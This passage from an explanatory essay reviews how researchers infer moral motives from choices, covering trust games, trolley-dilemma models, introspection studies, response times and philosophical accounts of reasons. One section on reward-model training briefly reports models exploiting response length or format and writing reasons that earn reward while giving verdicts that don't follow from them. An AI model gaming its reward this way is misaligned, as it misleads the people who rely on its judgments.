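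In a second analysis without the greedy students, the guilt-averse group shared a distinctive pattern of activity in regions including the anterior insula and the putamen, and the inequity-averse group shared another in regions including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 19 of the 21 opportunists, activity was closer to the guilt-averse pattern when the multiplier was six and closer to the inequity-averse pattern when it was two.

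This is good evidence that the groups differ in more than the amounts they return, but weaker evidence about their motives. The researchers can't read a motive directly from a pattern, and they named the patterns after groups they had formed from choices, one of which had five members. The opportunists' shift also fits both accounts of them, since a trustee who wants both to avoid disappointing the investor and to avoid falling behind would have to think about inequality mainly when the multiplier is low.

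The choices were also not perfectly matched. The study's formulas predict the same return for both motives at a multiplier of four only if the investor sends all ten tokens. If the investor sends six and keeps four, the trustee has 24. A guilt-averse trustee returns 12, but an inequity-averse one returns 10, which leaves both players with 14. The three groups' actual returns in these rounds did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but small differences could have contributed to the differences in brain activity.

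### How stable the motives are

A follow-up by van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020), *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, compared the scanner study's participants with two later samples from the same student population. In all three samples, inequity-averse trustees and opportunists were the two largest groups.

The 102 people in one sample played two versions of the game in a single session. The second version used multipliers of four, six and eight, and the investor always believed the multiplier was six. This tests another possible explanation of the opportunists. In the original game, a guilt-averse trustee sometimes has to give up every token, which might push people who would otherwise be guilt-averse into opportunism. In the new version, the same trustee would still keep 10 tokens out of 40. Yet only about 2% of the opportunists became guilt-averse. (A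 trustee who refuses to fall behind would not change either, because keeping 10 and returning 30 would still leave the investor ahead.)

People's values of Θ, which measures greed, had a correlation of 0.95 between the two versions. Their values of Φ, which separates guilt from inequity, had a correlation of 0.66, so the measurement of greed was more stable than the measurement of which moral rule people followed. Twenty-eight of the 102 people changed groups.

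For the other sample, van Baar and colleagues reversed the design. The multiplier was always four, but the investor believed it was two, four or six. A guilt-averse trustee should then change the return from round to round, while an inequity-averse one should not. If people had only been responding to whatever the experimenter varied, guilt aversion would have been more common than before and inequity aversion less common. Guilt aversion was somewhat more common, but inequity aversion was about as common as before.

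These results show that the mix of motives in this population is fairly stable, but not that individuals keep the same motive over time, because the researchers didn't retest the same people on a later day.

### Raising the investor's stakes

Stringhi (2024), in *Guilt and Fairness*, separated the same two motives by changing how much the investor stood to gain. In his simplified trust game, the investor can stay out or trust the other player (the trustee), who then shares or takes. He doubled the investor's payoffs for half of the participants and did not change the trustee's. Each cell gives the investor's payoff and then the trustee's.

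| Outcome | Ordinary stakes | Doubled stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Investor stays out | €4, €4 | €8, €4 |
| Investor trusts, trustee shares | €8, €8 | €16, €8 |
| Investor trusts, trustee takes | €0, €11 | €0, €11 |

Doubling the investor's payoffs increases the investor's disappointment when the trustee takes instead of sharing, so guilt-averse trustees should share more often. But sharing now leaves the trustee €8 behind the investor, so inequity-averse trustees should share less often. The trustee's own payoffs are the same in both games, so they can't explain a change in either direction.

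The experiment had 128 participants, half of them trustees, who each played eight rounds. Trustees shared 44.1% of the time with ordinary stakes and 20.3% with doubled stakes. Stringhi concludes that inequity aversion is the main motive for returning trust.

Like the hidden multiplier studies, this result suggests that consistent guilt aversion is rarer than inequity aversion, but it doesn't show that guilt is absent. The overall change is a net effect, so a few trustees may have shared more because of guilt while a larger number shared less. The result also concerns a dislike of having less than the other player. A trustee with both this dislike and a strong wish not to disappoint could return the same amounts as an opportunist in van Baar's game and still stop sharing in Stringhi's.

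The change in payoffs also lowered the chance of sharing that trustees thought investors expected. Their guesses averaged about 35% with ordinary stakes and 20% with doubled stakes. The investor would then expect 0.35 × €8 = €2.80 with ordinary stakes and 0.20 × €16 = €3.20 with doubled stakes, so the potential disappointment hardly grew. Stringhi avoids relying on these guesses by arguing that an investor who chooses to trust must think sharing at least as likely as not. The expected amount is then at least €8 with doubled stakes and at most €8 with ordinary ones. This argument works only if trustees reason carefully about what the investor's choice implies. If they didn't, the experiment was a weaker test of guilt than it appears, although guilt alone still wouldn't explain why sharing fell by half.

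However, trustees were more likely to share if they thought investors expected them to, with a correlation of 0.45. Guilt aversion predicts this correlation, but inequity aversion doesn't. People who already intend to share may also assume that others expect it of them, though, and Stringhi notes that his experiment wasn't well designed for studying the link.

### Doing what you would want everyone to do

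Some people may cooperate on principle rather than out of concern for the other player's payoff. Economists have formalized one version of Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Someone with this motive considers what they would get if the other player made the same choice.

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that such simple games don't separate altruism from inequity aversion. When the total is fixed, every euro that the richer player gives away both helps the other player and narrows the gap between them. Stanley and colleagues therefore let the total vary. For example, a player could choose between an equal option, where both get three points, and an unequal one, where the player still gets three but the other gets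 five. An altruist would prefer the unequal option, while someone who dislikes inequality would prefer the equal one.

To identify the Kantian motive as well, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, used games in which one player moves before the other. Players had an equal chance of being given either role, and decided in advance what they would do in both. The researchers modeled a player's utility as

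A player's utility is (1 − κ) × own payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead + κ × own payoff if both players used that player's strategy.

All four quantities are averages over the possible outcomes. κ is the strength of the Kantian motive, α is the dislike of being behind and β is the dislike of being ahead.

In one trust game, both players get 30 points if the first mover doesn't invest. If the first mover invests, the second mover can give back, so that both get R points, or keep everything, which leaves 10 for the first mover and 90 for the second. Suppose Kim would give back as second mover but is sure that the other player would keep everything. As first mover, she then expects to lose 20 points by investing, whether R is 50 or 70, so R shouldn't affect her decision if she cares only about how many points each player ends up with.

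If Kim is a Kantian, she also considers what would happen if both players followed her strategy. Both would get R if her strategy includes investing and 30 if it doesn't. Suppose κ is 0.25 and she doesn't mind being behind. She has a 50% chance of moving first, so the expected loss from investing counts for 0.75 × ½ × 20 = 7.5 points. The Kantian gain is 0.25 × (R − 30), which is 5 points when R is 50 and 10 when R is 70, so she will invest only when R is 70.

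In the experiment, 18% of first movers invested when R was 50 and 46% did when it was 70. Not all of this increase reflects Kantian motives, because people were also more optimistic when R was higher. On average, they put the chance that the other player would give back at 19% when R was 50 and 31% when it was 70. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked for these beliefs so that their model could account for them.

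The researchers collected choices in 18 games from 136 people and analyzed data from 112, excluding 24 people with extreme estimates. Treating everyone as a single typical player gave a κ of 0.10, an α of 0.16 and a β of 0.24. When the researchers allowed two or three types of player, each type had a κ between 0.09 and 0.15. Adding the Kantian term improved the fit even when the model already included inequity aversion and reciprocity, which means treating people better or worse depending on how they have behaved.

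But the estimates above depend partly on an assumption about risk, namely that people value 20 points exactly twice as much as 10. If each extra point is worth less than the one before, as in the researchers' alternative model, the typical player's κ rises to 0.20 and β falls from 0.24 to −0.01. The apparent dislike of being ahead disappears because a dislike of risk can now explain many cautious and even-handed choices. The alternative model fits the choices better. The evidence for some Kantian motive holds under both assumptions.

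### Three routes to a utilitarian answer

In the best-known moral dilemmas, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice the one utilitarian because it saves the most lives. This choice is a poor guide to motives, as Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology*. People may make it because they care about how many lives are saved, because they have only a weak aversion to causing harm, or because they generally prefer acting to doing nothing.

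People with more psychopathic traits tend to give more utilitarian answers. They are unlikely to care more than others about the general welfare, and Gawronski and Ng think it more plausible that they care less about causing harm.

Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate these influences. It uses four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a student volunteer abroad has a contagious virus, and the reader takes the role of the hospital's director.

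| Version | Possible action | If the virus spreads | What the moral norm favors | What the total favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give her a drug that stops the virus but will kill her | Children and old people die | Not acting | Acting |
| 2 | Same | People get stomach cramps | Not acting | Not acting |
| 3 | Send her home for treatment that will save her, at the risk of spreading the virus | People get stomach cramps | Acting | Acting |
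| 4 | Same | Children and old people die | Acting | Not acting |

Version 1 has the structure of the trolley problem. The model assumes that a person goes by the consequences with probability C. If not, they go by the norm with probability N. If they go by neither, they choose inaction with probability I. The probability that they go by neither and still act is r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The table gives each version's formula and its predictions for three invented people.

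| Version | Probability of acting | Olga: C = 0.4, N = 0.5, I = 0.5 | Paul: C = 0.1, N = 0.1, I = 0.44 | Rita: C = 0.1, N = 0.4, I = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C + r | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | r | 15% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | C + (1 − C)N + r | 85% | 64% | 91% |
| 4 | (1 − C)N + r | 45% | 54% | 81% |

Olga, Paul and Rita are equally likely to give the utilitarian answer in Version 1, but for different reasons. Olga cares most about the consequences, Paul is hardly bound by the norm, and Rita likes to act. Version 2 separates Olga from the others because she rarely kills the student when that would only prevent stomach cramps. Paul and Rita differ only in the versions where the norm calls for action.

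Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. Some of the results would not have shown up in ordinary trolley problems. For example, people who consider it important to be moral were more sensitive to both consequences and norms, but in a trolley problem these two effects push choices in opposite directions and can cancel out. In a study that tested people twice, a month apart, sensitivity to consequences and sensitivity to norms were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. The preference for inaction was much less stable, with a correlation of 0.41.

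However, C does not measure impartial benevolence. The review found no reliable link between C and people's self-reported concern for everyone's well-being. Gawronski and Ng stress that the three parameters describe patterns of answers, not the mental processes behind them. Olga's pattern shows that her answers depend on the overall outcome, but not why they do.

### Disputes over the four versions

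Critics of the model argue that the versions of its dilemmas differ in more ways than the researchers intended. Baron and Goodwin objected in 2020 to the versions in which the norm calls for action. In some of these, acting means overruling a colleague or a superior. A participant might refuse to avoid offending someone or out of fear of retaliation, and this refusal would be scored as weak sensitivity to norms or a preference for inaction. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues replied in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* that the critique rests partly on misunderstandings of the model.

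Researchers can fix this problem by rewriting the dilemmas. In *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026), an assistant chooses the harmful action, believing that the participant wants it, so the participant can reverse the decision without defying anyone.

A more basic objection is that the model uses one value of C for all four versions and one value of N for both kinds of norm. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer doubt that people would think about consequences as often when stomach cramps are at stake as when many lives are. They also question whether a rule against killing has the same force when someone has to undo another person's decision.

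Four percentages are barely enough to test these assumptions. The model has three free numbers, so its only constraint is that the gap between Versions 1 and 2 must equal the gap between Versions 3 and 4. Both gaps are 40 points for Olga and 10 for Paul and Rita. If each version had its own C and each kind of norm its own N, many different sets of values would produce the same four percentages.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, solved this by letting participants skip a dilemma if they were uncertain. The extra response option made it possible to estimate separate values of C and N for the different versions of a dilemma, and the best-fitting model needed eight parameters instead of the four needed if C and N were constant. This is a serious problem for comparisons between people, because if N differs between versions, a group with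 a low overall N may be less attached to the norm in general, or only less willing to step in when someone else is about to break it.

The model also can't represent feeling torn, because it assumes that people who take consequences into account always follow them. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) propose a version in which people may notice a conflict between the norm and the consequences. People who resolve the conflict follow the consequences with probability C/(C + N) and otherwise follow the norm, while those who can't resolve it skip the dilemma. The researchers found that conflict was more common in some versions of the dilemmas than in others, which the original model can't explain.

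These objections don't justify returning to the simple reading of trolley problems, because a critic who thinks that C and N vary between versions has even less reason to infer someone's motive from Version 1 alone.

### Whether a motive carries over

Even a clean intervention identifies a motive only in the situation the researchers studied. A hospital would still need to find out whether someone who splits tokens evenly in an experiment also cares about equality between patients.

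There is some evidence that motives carry over between similar tasks. The inequity-averse students in the scanner study were also more generous than the greedy and opportunistic ones in a separate task about dividing money. But guilt aversion in the game was unrelated to scores on a questionnaire about how readily people feel guilty. Van Baar and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire measures regret about past misdeeds, whereas the game involves disappointing a particular person. The word "guilt" may therefore refer to two different motives.

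Small changes in the question can also change people's answers. According to Gawronski and Ng, people are less sensitive to norms and more inclined toward inaction when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. In six studies, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that people's ranking of two actions in a sacrificial dilemma can reverse when the researcher asks for the judgment in a different way. A motive measured with one kind of question may not predict the answer to another, even about the same dilemma.

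But inconsistent behavior doesn't prove that someone's motives have changed. A guilt-averse trustee keeps nothing when the multiplier is two and two thirds of the tokens when it is six, in both cases to give the investor what the investor expects. Van Baar and colleagues similarly point out that two people may give the same amount in an experiment, one to protect their reputation and the other out of altruism, and then behave differently when nobody is watching. To find out how far a motive extends, researchers would have to run interventions on the same people in several kinds of situation. Few existing tasks can separate motives well enough for this.

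## Stated reasons and traces of the decision process

An intervention requires a new experiment for each pair of motives. Asking people why they chose as they did takes much less work, and they may mention considerations that no researcher thought to vary. Researchers can also record traces of the decision process, such as how long someone took to decide and which facts they looked at first. Either kind of evidence can favor one of two models that fit the choices equally well. But people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, and a slow answer can have many causes.

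### Twenty conversations about kidneys

Keswani and colleagues asked 20 interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that designs rules for allocating kidneys. After discussing which features of a patient should count, each interviewee chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained the choices aloud. The first case set one feature the interviewee had just called relevant against another. The other two cases were the same for everyone and came from a study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many participants had changed their answers when asked again.

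Half of the interviewees used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Three cared only whether a patient had any dependents. One of them compared one child losing a parent with two children losing a parent and said, "I think the suffering is enormous in both situations." Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewer had told them this was the average life expectancy on dialysis.

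When the choice was hard, eight people decided by a single feature and four gave each patient points. One of the four gave one patient three points, for dependents, years gained and normal weight, and the other patient two, for working hours and waiting time. This person then said that dependents and years gained counted for more, which turned the tally into a weighted sum.

Remarks like these can help researchers choose between equally accurate models. If participant P4 had made the remark about suffering, it would have favored the two-stage model over the almost equally accurate logistic regression. The interviews also distinguish two reasons for giving weight to a patient's drinking, which a balanced survey does not. Seven people used a patient's lifestyle to predict whether the patient would look after the kidney, while three held past drinking or smoking against the patient. The two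 groups should disagree about someone who drank heavily for years and has reliably stopped.

Four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their decisions. One had said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure about their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their choice. Many felt that assigning weights best described what they did, but they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. They also tended to confuse how they had chosen with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

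### Confident explanations that were wrong

*Telling more than we can know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, is the classic case against trusting such accounts. In one of their studies, 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

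Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint instead.

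The example closest to morality comes from Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no.

These results show that people can be confidently wrong about what influenced them, but not how often they are. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports. An influence on a group also needn't have affected every member. In another of their studies, students who had memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the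 target word rose from 10% to 20%. About half of the students who gave it after memorizing the pairs would therefore have done so anyway, and a student who said he named Tide because his mother uses it may have been right.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the usual reading of the stockings study misidentifies the target of introspection. A shopper may know that the last pair seemed best without knowing why. In the terms used earlier for the nurse and the volunteer, position is part of the planner and the wish for good stockings is part of the reward function, so a shopper can be wrong about the influence of position and still be right about wanting good stockings.

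### Condemning without a reason

A different worry is that people make moral judgments first and find reasons afterward. In 2000 Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about several stories, including one about a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Whenever a student condemned them because of harm, the interviewer pointed out that no harm had occurred. Approval rose only from 20% at the start to 32% at the end, and many of those who still disapproved said they couldn't explain why, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. If moral dumbfounding is typical, stated reasons are of little use for choosing between models.

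Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but felt unable to give them. They first asked 24 students how believable the story was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to them.

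They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. Fifteen of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 said at the end that they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

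A third study looked for people who really had no reason for their judgment. Of 53 students, 36 disapproved of what Julie and Mark did, but only four of these believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are never wrong. When the researchers interviewed these four, one changed her judgment, one gave up the principle about harmless acts, one said he had only been describing what society thinks, and one remained dumbfounded.

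The reanalysis convincingly shows that the interview method led people to withdraw reasons they still believed. It is less clear whether those reasons produced the judgment. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong, and someone who did this would still count as having a reason in their studies. Doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted disapproval better than disgust did, but a correlation among 53 students can't establish whether the doubts or the disapproval came first.

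### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether people notice when someone changes their stated moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A slip of paper then came off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two statements. When participants read some of their answers aloud and explained them, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that this should be permitted.

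People corrected fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then judged the recorded explanations, and they agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but even when they had chosen an answer at the very end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

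A fluent explanation is poor evidence that the reasons in it produced the answer. But these participants were explaining a false record of their views, and people may explain their answers more accurately when the record is true. The experiment also raises a problem for relying on choices instead, because someone who will defend either answer within a few minutes may not have had a firm view when they first answered.

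### Stated weights and fitted weights

A more direct test is to fit weights to someone's choices and compare them with the weights the person reports. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, weights obtained in different ways typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, thought that earlier research had underestimated people's insight into their own choices because it assumed that everyone uses a weighted sum. They had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and reported whether they had used each of three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, weighting all relevant attributes equally, or noting only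 which option was better on each attribute. The researchers fitted models that allowed for these shortcuts, and a weighted sum without any shortcut best described only 40% of participants.

The average correlation between the weights a person stated and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choices between homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half the people choosing homes had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were less accurate about their decision rule. Between 35% and 47% correctly described the whole combination of shortcuts they used, compared with 17% expected by chance.

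To test whether people were simply inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed those choices to other participants and paid them for accurate guesses of the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own weights that their choices don't reveal to others, and this knowledge could help a researcher decide between models that predict the choices equally well.

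The conditions favored accurate self-reports, though. A table listed the attributes, the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and few people are ashamed of preferences such as wanting a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices, people may prefer not to know about their biases, or may know about them and not admit them.

When a person's stated weights disagree with the weights fitted to their choices, the fitted weights may be wrong. Suppose someone gives youth and years gained a weight of 0.5 each, says so truthfully, and makes 100 choices. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, sampling error alone will make the fitted weights differ from each other by 0.6 or more about half the time, as 0.8 and 0.2 do. A researcher would therefore often conclude that this person doesn't know what they care about. With uncorrelated features,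 a gap that large would occur only about 4% of the time.

Realistic cases make the problem hard to avoid. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, built its scenarios from real patients and ran into high correlations between the clinical signs. Asking for more judgments has its own cost, because nurses who get bored may start to judge differently. Correlated attributes may also be part of the reason for the lower figure for films, since real films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue. (The comparison with observers is safer, because the researchers scored both groups against the same fitted weights.)

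*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes such tests as comparing two attempts to recover a model, one from the person's judgments and one from their description. Either attempt can fail. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports that 32 British family doctors were no better at recognizing the prescribing policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. It would therefore be odd to assume that either the stated or the fitted policy is the doctor's true one.

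### Using a report without fully believing it

A researcher doesn't have to accept or reject a report outright. One option is to let it change the probabilities of the rival models. Suppose someone's choices fit Model 1 (0.8 on years gained, 0.2 on youth) and Model 2 (the reverse) equally well, so the odds are even. The person then says that years gained matter more to them. If such reports are right 70% of the time, whichever model is true,

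new odds = old odds × P(report if Model 1) / P(report if Model 2) = 1 × 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3.

The probability of Model 1 rises from 50% to 70%. The researcher can then ask the person to choose between two patients from the earlier search for test cases, one much younger and the other with much more to gain. Model 1 gives the older patient a 0.77 chance of being chosen, and Model 2 gives 0.23. If the person picks the older patient, the probability of Model 1 rises to 89%. If they pick the younger one, it falls to 41%, below the original 50%, because the choice is stronger evidence than the report it contradicts.

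On average, a report of this quality provides about half as much evidence as one of those test cases. That is still more than 40 random pairs provide when the features have a correlation of 0.9. Asking the same question five times doesn't provide five times as much evidence, because someone who is mistaken about their reasons will probably repeat the mistake.

Even if reports are right 70% of the time overall, one answer can be stronger evidence than the other. People who favor the young may be reluctant to say so, since it sounds like discrimination, which can make the admission more informative when they do. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and "years gained" is the reason given by 90% of those who care more about years gained and 50% of those who care more about youth. Reports are still right 70% of the time, but hearing "years gained" raises the probability of Model 1 only to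 64%, while hearing "youth" raises the probability of Model 2 to 83%.

Reports are also useful as predictions. Someone who says that only having dependents matters, not how many, should be indifferent between a patient with one dependent and an otherwise identical patient with two. The researcher can test this with a few new pairs, whether the person arrived at the claim by introspection or by guessing. Testing many people this way would also show how reliable their reports are, so researchers wouldn't have to assume a figure like 70%.

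The strongest way to use a person's stated reasons is as a constraint that excludes every model contradicting them. Among the near-optimal models for the equal weigher, the weight on years gained ran from −0.13 to 1.13. If this person says that youth never counts against a patient and that years gained count at least as much as youth, only weights from 0.5 to 1 remain, or about 40% of the range. But later choices can't overturn a constraint as they can a probability, so constraints are best kept for claims that have already passed a test.

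### Reasons attached to preference labels

Developers of reward models face the same choice about how to use reasons. *R-Align* (2026) notes that standard training uses only people's final preferences, which allows a model to rely on a response's length or format instead of its quality. A written reason could help, because "the second answer has a bug" and "the second answer is too short" can explain the same preference but imply different choices in the next case.

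*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) tests this with HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences with written justifications. The researchers broke each justification into a checklist of separate points, then rewarded a model both for picking the preferred response and for giving matching reasons. This worked better than rewarding the pick alone, by a large margin on computer code, where models trained only on picks hadn't learned to check whether the code was correct. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model wrote reasons that earned the reward and then gave verdicts that didn't follow from them.

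*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) provides some of the most relevant evidence on unfamiliar cases. Its reward models write out their reasoning before predicting which of two images people prefer, and a second model, the listener, checks the reasoning. Adding the listener to training improved predictions on images from newer generators. Training models only to imitate written reasoning is less promising because they often overfit to patterns in their examples, according to *RM-R1* (2025), which adds a stage of reinforcement learning to help them generalize.

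In much of this work, though, a model writes the reasons. *RationalRewards* (2026) has a model write a rationale that fits each human preference. On three image benchmarks, the resulting reward model predicts preferences better than all the open score-only models it was compared with. But a rationale written to fit a known answer resembles the explanations in the clipboard experiment, where people also had to account for an answer in front of them. If someone liked a picture for its colors and the model credits the composition, checking the rationale against the preference label won't catch the error. The reasons people give can be wrong too, but they at least come from the person who made the choice.

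### How long a choice takes

Response times don't depend on people's ability to explain themselves. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees, for example, decided quickly when every feature he or she cared about favored the same patient. The drift-diffusion model, a version of which predicted kidney choices about as well as logistic regression, describes why this might happen. Evidence for one option over the other builds up at an average rate v, the drift, with random fluctuations along the way. The person chooses A when the total reaches a and B when it reaches −a. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second,

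P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)) and average time = (a/v) × tanh(av).

The first formula is logistic and depends only on the product of a and v. Someone with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does someone with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. The first person has the stronger preference and the second is more cautious. We can't tell them apart from their choices, but the first takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide and the second takes 3.05.

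Decision times can also help to separate Models 1 and 2 on pairs where both models favor the same patient. If two patients would gain the same number of years but one is younger by two standard deviations, the younger patient's lead is 0.4 under Model 1 and 1.6 under Model 2. With a boundary of 1 and a drift of half the lead, which reproduces the logistic model, Model 2 predicts a decision about 16% faster than Model 1 does. For two patients who differ only in years gained, Model 1 predicts the faster decision. Comparing one person's times on both kinds of pair would favor one model, as long as the person is equally cautious in both.

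Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove the more general result that how often a person picks A over B doesn't show which one they prefer, unless we make assumptions about the noise in their choices. Suppose that on 60 occasions out of 100, A seems better by 1 point, and on the other 40, B seems better by 4. The person then picks A 60% of the time, although B is better by 1 point on average.

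Response times can distinguish between equally accurate models if people decide faster when the difference between the options seems larger. The researcher then counts the choices made before each possible deadline. The table gives invented totals for two people who each choose between the same patients 100 times.

| Choices made within | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 for A, 10 for B | 5 for A, 20 for B |
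| 10 seconds | 45 for A, 25 for B | 30 for A, 35 for B |
| Any time | 60 for A, 40 for B | 60 for A, 40 for B |

Choosing an option within five seconds means that it seemed better by at least a certain amount, which is the same for A and B. If a person chooses A more often than B within every time limit, as the first person does, then feelings of at least any given strength favor A more often than B, so A must be better on average. The second person's quick choices favor B, so the test is inconclusive, and a researcher who relied on the 60% could be wrong.

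This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. If the noise is symmetric, researchers can also use response times to infer which of two options a person prefers, even when the person has never compared them. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, a condition economists call Fechnerian, they can predict how often the person would choose each option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that standard random-utility and drift-diffusion models always produce data that pass the basic test, so a failure is a sign that these models are wrong for that person.

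The assumption about speed is the weak point in moral cases. People may read a long patient description slowly, or hesitate over an obvious choice because it feels terrible to turn someone away. Someone who remembers an earlier answer will repeat it quickly whatever they feel, so it is hard to collect a hundred repetitions in which they decide afresh. The basic result also shows only which patient someone prefers, not why. A simple drift-diffusion model can't separate indifference from conflict, for the same reason the standard choice model can't.

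### What people look at

Researchers can also record the information people use, by tracking their eyes or by hiding each fact until the person asks for it. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, for example, combines eye tracking with weights fitted to people's judgments.

Recording which features a person looks at before choosing can distinguish models that give the same answer to every survey question. In the earlier example with dependents, decades gained and waiting time, a lexicographic rule and a weighted sum agreed on all 351 pairs. But someone following the lexicographic rule can stop at the first feature on which the two patients differ. They need only the number of dependents in 243 of the pairs, and 1.4 features per pair on average. Someone using the weighted sum would normally read all three. If a person repeatedly decides after seeing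 only the number of dependents, the decades gained can't have affected those choices.

Even so, a weighted adder who knows the survey well might stop reading just as early after realizing that the other two features can never make up for one dependent. A person may also read every fact and ignore most of them, so reading everything is weaker evidence for a weighted sum than stopping early is against it. The recording method can also change how people decide. If participants have to click to uncover each fact, some may start to use a single feature to save effort.

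## Whether there is one true set of reasons to find

Test cases, experiments and eye tracking can reveal someone's reasons only if there are definite reasons to find. Two choice models are rivals if they are accounts of the same thing, but philosophers disagree about what that thing is. Moral theories can tie completely, because two of them can imply the same verdict in every possible case and still give different reasons for it.

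### Same verdicts, different reasons

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, separate a moral theory's verdicts from its reasons. The verdicts specify which options are permissible in each situation. The reasons structure specifies which properties of the options matter in that situation and how sets of those properties rank against each other. An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every other available option. In symbols,

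permissible options in K = { x : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available y }.

Here K is the situation, x is an available option, N(x, K) is the set of x's relevant properties, and ⊵ means "ranks at least as high as."

Suppose three patients need the same kidney and would gain 20, 12 and 5 years of life from it. Hanna wants the kidney to add as many years as possible. Omar thinks that each patient has a claim to the kidney, that patients who would gain more years have stronger claims, and that it is wrong to pass over a stronger claim for a weaker one.

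| Who gets the kidney | What matters to Hanna | What matters to Omar | Verdict of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who would gain 20 years | Adds 20 years | No stronger claim passed over | Permissible |
| Patient who would gain 12 years | Adds 12 years | Passes over a stronger claim | Wrong |
| Patient who would gain 5 years | Adds 5 years | Passes over a stronger claim | Wrong |

Hanna and Omar will agree however many patients are waiting. They might disagree about a treatment that could go either to one patient who would gain 20 years or to three who would gain 8 each. Hanna would treat the three because they would gain 24 years in total. But if Omar thinks claims add up, so that three people can together have a stronger claim than one, he will treat the three as well, and he and Hanna will then agree in every possible case.

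Hanna and Omar would still explain their decisions differently. Hanna would tell a patient she turned down that the kidney will do more good elsewhere, and Omar would say that somebody else had a stronger claim.

Models 1 and 2, which put opposite weights on youth and years gained, make different predictions about an older patient with more to gain, but Hanna and Omar would make the same choice in every case. The planner-reward theorem also produced accounts that no behavior could tell apart, but some were absurd, such as the one in which the nurse hates everything he does. Hanna and Omar both have sensible reasons, and neither makes mistakes.

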